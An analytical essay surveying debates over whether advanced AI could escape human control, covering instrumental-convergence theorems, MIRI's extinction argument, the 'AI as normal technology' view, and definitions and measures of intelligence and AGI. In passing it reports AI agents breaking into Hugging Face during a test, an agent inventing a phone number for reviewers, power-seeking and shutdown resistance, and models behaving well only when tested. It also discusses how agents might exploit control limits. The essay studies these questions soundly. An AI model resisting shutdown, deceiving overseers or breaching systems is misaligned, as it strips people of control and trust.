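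The result about shutdown depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Its broadest version applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If the agent in the example looked only one step ahead, it would compare just two states, on and off, and shutdown would be the better choice half the time.

The tendency of optimal agents to seek power is the only step in the argument that has been proved, and the proof covers less than people often assume. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would mean disempowering others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the mathematics to many agents that don't choose perfectly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats power-seeking as a serious danger but notes that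 such results describe tendencies across many possible goals, not facts about any particular agent.

The theorem is also in some tension with the third premise. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking insofar as trained systems optimise the reward they were trained on, but the CoinRun agent shows that a system may do something else. Applying the theorem to whatever goal the system did learn requires assuming that it pursues this goal consistently and well, which critics of the second premise dispute.

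Thorstad's sharpest criticism is of the counting itself. Suppose engineers replaced the single "off" state with a large set of harmless dream states that the agent could move between but never leave. With nine dream states in the example, the best outcome would be a dream in nine cases out of twelve, and the same reasoning would predict that most agents would choose sleep. If that prediction is right, engineers can easily fix the danger. If it is wrong because a clever agent would see that the dreams are all much the same, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

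A defender can reasonably reply that the futures open to a running system differ in ways that matter for most goals, while nine kinds of sleep do not. But this reply requires some knowledge of which goals the system is likely to have, and the counting argument was supposed to work without it.

### Gallow's random agent

Gallow concedes more to people who worry about this than most critics do. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia that always acts rationally on its desires, which are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia can care about how an outcome comes about as well as about the outcome itself. Gallow then asks what we could predict about Sia's choices.

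In a single decision between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With more options, or a series of decisions, he finds that Sia would be somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her own desires in many situations, and to choose paths that offer more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

The bias towards later choices resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow shows that it can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette opens up many more sequences of choices, so a Sia with random desires would probably play at least once. An agent that valued its own survival above all would take the safe option.

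Gallow also warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, a small bias towards some dangerous act would not make that act probable. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

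Gallow still accepts that an agent inclined to keep its desires may be unlikely to let people switch it off in order to change them, which is when developers would most need the switch to work. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias toward keeping desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

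### Trained goals are not random

Developers don't choose a system's goals at random. Gallow calls this a fair concern about Bostrom's argument, but sets it aside to test the rest. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Thorstad thinks the point seriously weakens arguments that count possible goals. He uses himself as an example, since he values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her. Those two values could be swapped on paper, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become a robber, because his upbringing was never likely to produce the swapped version. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might have valued wouldn't make him any more dangerous.

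This removes one reason for alarm, but whether another replaces it depends on how developers train AI. Rewarding honesty and deference would make the dangerous goals rarer than in a random draw, while rewarding the completion of month-long projects by any means could make them more common, because a system that lets someone stop it in the second week doesn't finish. Modern training does some of both. The fourth premise therefore depends on the effects of particular training methods, which experiments can address but a theorem about all possible goals cannot. Measurement can partly answer how far today's models have acquired goals of their own.

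### From having a reason to escaping

A system that has a reason to resist people may still be unable to. The three conditions in Bengio's report are propensity, capability and opportunity. The first four premises mostly concern propensity, which leaves the other two conditions to consider.

On capability, MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human in three days. These are good reasons not to expect progress to stop at the human level, but Go has fixed rules, and the program could play against itself as many times as needed. A system trying to escape would face people who change the rules, and it would have few chances to practise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got past real barriers,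 but staying out of everyone's control would be much harder.

Thorstad adds that the amount of power matters. Most people seek some money and influence, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Anyone arguing from the fourth premise to a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and would care too little about that result to hold back. He thinks nobody has shown this. Gallow suggests that some systems might do better with people around, depending on what they desired.

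MIRI answers that a system relentless enough to do valuable long-term work would treat people who interfere like any other obstacle. This might be only a nuisance if the system were as clever as we are, but if it were far cleverer, developers might not get a second chance, so they could not fix their mistakes by trial and error as they do now. MIRI also expects many of the important problems not to appear in weaker systems at all. That could be true, but it makes the position hard to test, because bad behaviour in today's models supports it while good behaviour is only weak evidence against it.

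MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% if governments do not soon respond aggressively. That is very high for a conclusion that depends on so many steps. Four of the five premises are open to dispute, and extinction is a further step, since a system could escape control without killing everyone. If each of those five steps had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 59%. To reach 90% overall, each would need to be about 98% likely. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by a writer who agrees with about half of the book, finds that Yudkowsky and Soares prove a fair bit less than they claim. But a reader who gave each step even odds would still arrive at a chance of about 3%.

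## The view that AI remains a tool under human direction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they also expect people to stay in charge of it without needing drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, has become the best-known alternative to the argument that superintelligence will escape control.

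In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies with large effects, such as electricity and the internet. They compare AI's likely effects to those of the Industrial Revolution, but expect the change to take decades. They think the harms that deserve most attention will come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends.

### Capability and power

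*Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an Ezra Klein Show interview with Narayanan, distinguishes intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. In his and Kapoor's account, power is what matters for control. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. A model's power likewise depends on what it can access. Even if it can plan a perfect bank transfer, it can't make the transfer without access to an account.

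The argument that AI could escape human control is that growing capability leads to power, and power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that we can keep capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that a powerful system would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep such systems from gaining power by limiting what even a very capable one can do in the world.

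They argue that slow adoption gives people time to do this. A new method has to become a product, people have to decide to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around production lines. The program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because a car can't learn by crashing thousands of times.

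Hospitals also have good reason to be slow to adopt AI. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

This history may not be a good guide to AI. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Unlike a dynamo, AI might eventually do some of the work of redesigning the factory around itself.

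Slow adoption also does little to delay someone who wants to cause harm, since a criminal gang doesn't have to satisfy a regulator before it uses a new model. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves in a May 2026 essay on their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, replying to Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson, a journalist, accepted their account of jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. An AI system that had escaped control wouldn't need to wait for adoption either, so the case against escape has to rest mainly on control.

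### Control without outthinking the system

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the people controlling an advanced AI will have AI to help them, whereas the control problem is often pictured as humans alone trying to outwit a vast, confined mind. They doubt that an AI system alone will be much more capable than people working with AI, except where speed decides the result, as in chess. For fast jobs such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic tools and leave people in charge of the whole plant.

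Some proponents of this view see only a limited role for two popular safeguards. They argue that training a model to behave well leaves safety decisions to the model. Requiring a person to approve every action is slow, so either the person starts approving actions without reading them or the company loses business to a less careful rival.

Engineers have long used methods that fall between these extremes on other systems. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices. The company can give the agent one account with a small balance, hold payments to new recipients until someone checks them, and cut the agent off automatically if it spends too much. These limits don't require anyone to know the agent's goals or to be cleverer than it is. Regulators introduced similar automatic cut-offs for share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs probably played a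 part. A September 2025 guide to the essay, published by AI as Normal Technology, says that control without alignment doesn't "even seem particularly hard".

That claim is too confident when applied to agents that are good at breaking into computers. A spending limit is software, and agents like those in the Hugging Face break-in could exploit its flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same models to search their own systems for flaws, and can put several layers of protection in an attacker's way. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download these tools, they became a core part of defence. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that AI may again give attackers the advantage, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. An escaped agent could exploit the same weaknesses as a human attacker.

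Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning its true probability might be zero. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, they were uncertain about its path, and further measurements resolved that uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind the paperclip machine are true of real systems.

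Proponents of this view doubt those assumptions because organisations usually require a system to perform well on unimportant work before giving it important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

However, a good record in small jobs helps only if it predicts behaviour in large ones. The CoinRun agent did well until researchers moved the coin. A more capable system might also behave well only when it can tell that people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They could be right, but Pachocki has admitted that OpenAI's main check is becoming less dependable, which suggests that the engineering is not keeping up at one leading company.

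### Who would impose the limits

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that society shapes what AI can do and that regulation should target AI's applications. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer to regulate use rather than development, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. They point out that most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not anyone uses AI.

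Regulating AI by its use is attractive to a legislature because the regulators already exist, know what harm looks like in their own field, and don't have to decide whether AI is a new kind of mind. But this approach doesn't cover a system before it is put to use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no hospital or bank was using them, so a use-based rule would not have applied to them.

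Competition may also weaken the institutions meant to impose limits. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem, and that regulators ended them in industries such as meatpacking and steamboats by making companies bear the costs of the harm they caused. Waymo, the careful company in self-driving cars, has done better than its more aggressive rivals. Cruise lost its licence and then fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

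The cause of a car crash is usually obvious, though. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a case that went worse, because its harms were hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act, and they expect some future uses of AI to resemble it. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although rivalry between states is one of the strongest reasons to deploy a system before it is ready. Pachocki doubts that one company's restraint would be enough, which suggests that developers are already under strong pressure to deploy early.

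Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and overseeing it, much as factory workers came to run machines. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that nobody has explained why AI couldn't do that work too, including managing other AIs. If AI could do it more cheaply, firms that kept human supervisors would be at a disadvantage.

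In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that the technology does not have to develop this way, since researchers and companies can choose to build AI that makes teams of people more capable. According to the original essay, handing over whole tasks makes systems harder to understand and control, and this danger will discourage firms from handing over too much. That is plausible when a firm bears the harm from its own mistakes, but if the harm falls on others, a company could gain by removing the people who supervise its AI even if society lost. This would be a step towards the passive loss of control described earlier.

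### How the predictions fared in 2026

Most of the early economic evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. Thompson found in May that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. In November, Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, told a conference of historians that people were adopting generative AI in an entirely normal way, in remarks he posted as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). But figures like Thompson's could miss an early effect on employment, because a firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off.

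The progress of AI agents is harder to reconcile with this view. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably as a major barrier to useful agents. By May 2026, they and their collaborators were citing "mounting evidence" that agents could work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no supervision.

They had helped produce some of that evidence. In April they reported asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which required writing code, publishing a privacy policy, filling in forms and passing a review. The agent succeeded after two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. It forgot where it had stored the correct login details, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, of which building and submitting the app accounted for only $25.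 Such an agent still needs supervision, but one person could supervise many agents that make only two errors each.

The July break-in challenges a more basic part of the framework. The 2025 guide says that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, so people need not worry so much about the speed of development. At Hugging Face, the harm came from a developer's own test. One could reply that connecting the agents to the outside world was already a kind of deployment. That would preserve the principle, but rules about deployment would then have to cover what happens inside a laboratory. Some sceptics have not changed their minds. When Lehmann (2026) interviewed Kaplan in October for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* about what the year's rogue-agent incidents did and didn't show, Kaplan still thought the "doomers" were wrong.

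Narayanan and Kapoor now give much more attention to recursive self-improvement than they did in their original essay, which discussed it only briefly. The 2025 guide argued that the limits on AI's power lie mostly outside the system, so an AI could not overcome them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement made the future unlike the past.

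In November the two founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, and its first listed research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report an early result in favour of their view. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on this kind of work and on tasks where success is easy to check, where it has improved rapidly. They plan to repeat the test with better models. They also say that existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. This is a significant admission, because their view relies on those institutions to keep AI under control.

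Other people who expect gradual change also think a sudden one is possible. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, although his median date for full automation is 2040.

The essay's most specific predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These would be good tests if everyone agreed on which tools the people could use. The essay compares AI with teams of people who may use some automated tools, and its companion guide adds that better AI can improve the teams' performance too. If the teams may use the best available model, the predictions become very hard to refute.

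### Superintelligence as a political story

Some critics focus more on who benefits from talk of superintelligence than on the reasoning behind it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls such talk an "apparatus of power". He notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk have warned of catastrophe while racing to build the technology. He argues that these warnings make the builders look like humanity's reluctant guardians, who need enormous investment and little regulation, while lawmakers pay less attention to people AI already affects, such as the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates.

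Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the apocalyptic story about AI is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. Gebru, the computer scientist he interviews, stresses the environmental damage from data centres. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace today's debate to 1990s science fiction in which machines rapidly became superintelligent and had goals of their own.

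A claim can be true even if a developer benefits from it. Many of the warnings also come from people who want to stop the companies. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposes, for example, would probably not help a company trying to build it. Companies can also benefit from the opposite claim, since a developer facing an expensive safety law would want lawmakers to see its product as an ordinary tool.

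It is also less clear than O'Sullivan suggests that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. One of his examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which put its strictest duties on developers of very large models but also addressed civil rights and labour. Sceptics of superintelligence can also take present harms seriously. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on problems such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

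The criticism is still useful to a legislator. A company that warns of danger should provide evidence that outsiders can check. A rule that only the largest developers can afford to follow may entrench them, whatever the motives of the people who proposed it. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies partly because they expect this to concentrate the market.

### Earlier prophecies of doom

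*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares fears about AI to earlier panics. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. In the early 1970s, writers said the Earth could not sustain four billion people, but it now has eight billion. Lewis thinks nuclear war is the only real existential threat that technology has produced, and that it led people to expect the same danger from other inventions. He worries that exaggerated fear will lead to laws that hold back economies and hurt poorer people most.

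The record is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of doom, but Lewis treats it as nearly a refutation. Some predicted disasters didn't happen because people acted on the warnings. Plant breeders developed higher-yielding crops, for instance, and governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. One of his examples is also weaker than it looks. He mocks a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and gives Covid-19's toll as seven million, which is roughly the number of officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

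Past survival is also flawed evidence about extinction, because any society able to compile such a list would find that every prediction of its own extinction had failed, however lucky it had been. Lewis's own exception shows that a new technology can create an existential threat. A list of failed prophecies compiled in 1935 would not have helped anyone foresee nuclear weapons.

### Zeng Yi on machines that do not understand

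Zeng Yi, the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, called current AI "only an information processing system", powerful but with no real understanding of what people mean by love. He still supports stopping work on superintelligence, because nobody has scientific evidence of how to keep it safe. He spoke by video at a discussion that Sanders held on Capitol Hill in spring 2026, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

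Zeng thinks AI's lack of understanding is part of the danger. Companies encourage people to believe that their products truly understand, and people who believe it can't foresee how the systems will hurt them. One journalist didn't believe Zeng when he said that AI doesn't really have emotions. He thinks misunderstanding today's AI could lead to catastrophe even without superintelligence.

In Zeng's account, people begin to lose control when they choose to hand decisions to AI. They then can't tell whether or when to step in, partly because the system works too fast for them to see the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar concern about the powers people grant to machines, but Zeng is much less confident that people will grant them wisely.

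He also describes AI as a mirror. His institute sorted the safety threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart in human society for every one. This is consistent with the case of the language model that had picked up blackmail from human writing. But categories as broad as deception and theft would have human counterparts whatever caused the machine's behaviour, so the count is weak evidence about the cause.

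Zeng goes too far when he cites the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to suggest that provably safe AI may be impossible. Their results rule out a general method that could settle every such question about every program, but engineers can still prove that a particular program has a particular property, and already do so for some critical software. Doing this for a large neural network is much harder, partly because nobody can yet state precisely what "safe" would mean for it.

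Hinton thinks language models do understand sentences, so he would dispute the premise. But Zeng's warning about trust doesn't depend on whether they do. A model could understand every word of a conversation about grief and still give advice that harms the grieving person, who may take its fluency as a sign that it cares.

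## Whether intelligence is one thing that can be measured

Anyone who says that AI will soon be smarter than people assumes that both can be measured on one scale. Hinton makes this claim freely, while Pachocki doubts that human and machine intelligence are directly comparable. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that this disagreement, which researchers seldom state, explains why they can draw opposite conclusions about AI's dangers from the same results.

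### Realists and pluralists

Realists hold that a single process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists think intelligence is many separate capacities, each suited to a particular kind of creature in particular surroundings, and that no common standard exists for ranking systems.

Oldenburg and colleagues use the desert ant as one example. It tracks how far and in which directions it has walked, then works out the way home. This method suits a flat desert without landmarks, but it would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles. A pluralist concludes that the ant's method is good only relative to a place. A realist replies that ants and hikers solve the same problem by different means, so we can compare how well they solve it. The pluralist answers that people have imposed the description "the same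 problem" on the ant.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, almost any species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that a pluralist should ask other questions about a system, such as how dangerous it is to others.

Few people need to accept either view whole. A researcher might believe in one underlying process and still test each ability separately because nobody has a good general test. But people who hold the two views interpret the same facts differently. When GPT-4 did well in many subjects at once, one group of researchers called it an early and incomplete AGI. A pluralist could say instead that its training text contained enough patterns to cover many subjects. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who distrusts talk of "first steps"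 towards general intelligence, quotes an engineer who compared such talk to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most ambitious attempt at a single scale is the one that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

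Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every μ in E

- **π** is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It gives the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
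- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its results after each has been multiplied by its weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

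The measure sensibly gives narrow systems very low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would do extremely well in one environment with a small weight and badly almost everywhere else. A crude program that only kept a table of which actions had worked would score higher, because it could learn a little in a great many environments.

Nobody can calculate the score, though, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from our senses, so they wondered whether some learning algorithms might outscore us.

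The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. A hospital ward would take an enormous program to describe, so an agent's performance there would count for almost nothing compared with its performance in tiny puzzles. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but a difference of only 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

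### How the weights decide the winner

A simple example with two tests shows the same difficulty. Suppose system A scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in long office projects, while system B scores 60 and 70.

| | Mathematics | Long office projects | Total at 50% / 50% | Total at 30% / 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 40 | 67.5 | 56.5 |
| System B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 67 |

With equal weights, A is ahead. If mathematics counts for 30% and office projects for 70%, B is well ahead. B overtakes A when the weight on mathematics falls below about 46%. The weights can't be derived from the scores, and a mathematics department and an insurance company could have good reasons to choose different ones.

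Some comparisons don't need weights. A third system that scored 97 and 80 would beat both A and B however anyone weighted the tests. Superintelligence would come close to this case, so a pluralist who thinks overall rankings are arbitrary could still recognise a machine that was better than us at nearly every task on a long list.

Weights also matter less if abilities rise together, as they often have in AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found that many capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in pre-training. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that puts models on one scale, with GPT-5.4 at about 156 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 at about 144. This pattern is the best evidence for a practical kind of realism, since such an index can usefully summarize progress. It is weaker evidence for one underlying capacity,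 because a developer that spends ten times as much on a model usually gives it more of everything, so abilities could improve together without having a common source.

### Schwitzgebel's case against a single line

Schwitzgebel's phrase "strange intelligence" comes from a larger argument he makes with Kendra Chilson, a fellow philosopher at the University of California, Riverside. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects the common picture in which AI moves along a line from narrow systems through human-level AGI to superintelligence.

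They object first to the human mark on that line, which moves because people stop treating a task as proof of intelligence once a machine can do it, as happened with chess. The mark is also vague. One person could list every type of mental task, weight each one and calculate a total, but someone else could build an equally plausible model with a very different result. They also see little reason to make our own species the standard. Apes presumably have some general intelligence even though they can't spell, and people are bad at tasks that other creatures find easy, such as detecting electrical fields in water.

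Their deeper objection is that the line may not measure anything real. Much like Legg and Hutter, they judge general intelligence by how widely a system can achieve goals across different settings. But they think there are too many possible goals and environments, and that any way of weighting them would be arbitrary. Even if people with high IQ scores usually have broader abilities too, a language model with a high score might lack them.

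Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence familiar if it resembles ours in its behaviour and inner workings, and strange if it doesn't. We should therefore expect strange intelligence to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. They point to image classifiers, programs that label pictures and can mislabel an object after a change too small for a person to notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that a classifier understood nothing, but later experiments found that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

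A single bizarre failure or brilliant success therefore does not show whether an AI system has general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also endorse the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who wait for AI to act just like us before they worry about superintelligence may be caught off guard, because a system could go from strange to extremely powerful without a humanlike stage.

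Their argument is strongest against exact scores and thresholds. It is less persuasive when they predict that people will probably keep some mental advantages for as long as our architecture differs from AI's. Different designs are likely to have different strengths, but that doesn't guarantee people will remain better at anything. For example, calculators work quite differently from brains, and people no longer beat them at any kind of arithmetic.

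### Three definitions of AGI

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio, who warn about advanced AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models. The group divides intelligence into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and speed, using a theory that psychologists built from about a century of human test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

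GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories. It could not reliably recall a story that a user had told it the day before. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that an AI with no lasting memory could still earn nine points for speed, and asks whether anyone should call such a system generally intelligent.

The total depends heavily on how one combines the ten scores. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 44%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to simple averaging. The geometric mean, a familiar alternative, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero would reduce GPT-5's total to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be crippled by amnesia, and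 they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

Their definition does have the advantage that psychologists chose the abilities before the current dispute began. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that nobody can quietly narrow the list after seeing how a model performs, and that the definition leaves out autonomous agency. A system could therefore reach 100% without any tendency to act on its own, so the claim about generality is separate from the claim about goals.

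The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

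"As efficiently" could mean several things, however. Astra needed fewer moves than people did, but each of its nearly perfect runs through the test cost more than $17,000, while the electricity to power a human brain through one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet. By that standard, Astra learns very inefficiently.

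OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the world to the AGI era and said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement included a definition or a test. Brockman also said the term no longer had any role in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI.

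These definitions classify current models differently. GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI on the Hendrycks definition. In August 2026, the definition's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a newer model's score would depend a lot on whether testers let it use memory software. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress but does not claim it is AGI, partly because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear endings. The charter's definition supports Brockman least, since much valuable work is physical and Astra is still unreliable at some office work.

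Other people think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that it arrived when models acquired language, because users could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He treats generality as separate from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. The distinction is helpful, though it makes "AGI" a much less impressive milestone than most people expect.

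Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in arguing that a definition of intelligence should be judged by how well it serves a purpose, not by whether it is right or wrong. A psychologist comparing minds may therefore need a different definition from a legislator trying to prevent a cyberattack.

### What models could and could not do in 2026

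The most impressive evidence of high ability comes from mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model with helping to solve problems that had been open for years. In the same month, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that answers the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

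Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that we can't tell from a high test score whether a model has the ability being tested or saw similar questions in its training data. That is a reasonable doubt about many benchmarks, but it is a weak objection when a model solves an open problem, because there was no answer in the training data. A computer has checked the Navier–Stokes proof, so we don't have to take OpenAI's word that AI can produce new mathematics of the highest order.

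The Navier–Stokes proof is much weaker evidence of breadth, because reinforcement learning works best on easily checked work such as mathematics. AGI Society adds that a more capable internal model found the proof and Astra helped to formalise and verify it, so the achievement is not Astra's alone. The proof also would not raise a model's score on the Hendrycks definition, because that scale stops at what a highly proficient adult can do, and GPT-5 already had the full ten points for mathematics.

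Astra did far worse on some practical tests. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles office work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers complex professional tasks. Astra often fails at these tasks, but showing that it fails more than people do would require human scores on the same tasks. Huxiu reports that Astra could work independently for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate was acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the required rate was 80%. An employer who needed accounts to be right four times out of five would therefore find Astra much less capable than the 12-hour figure suggests.

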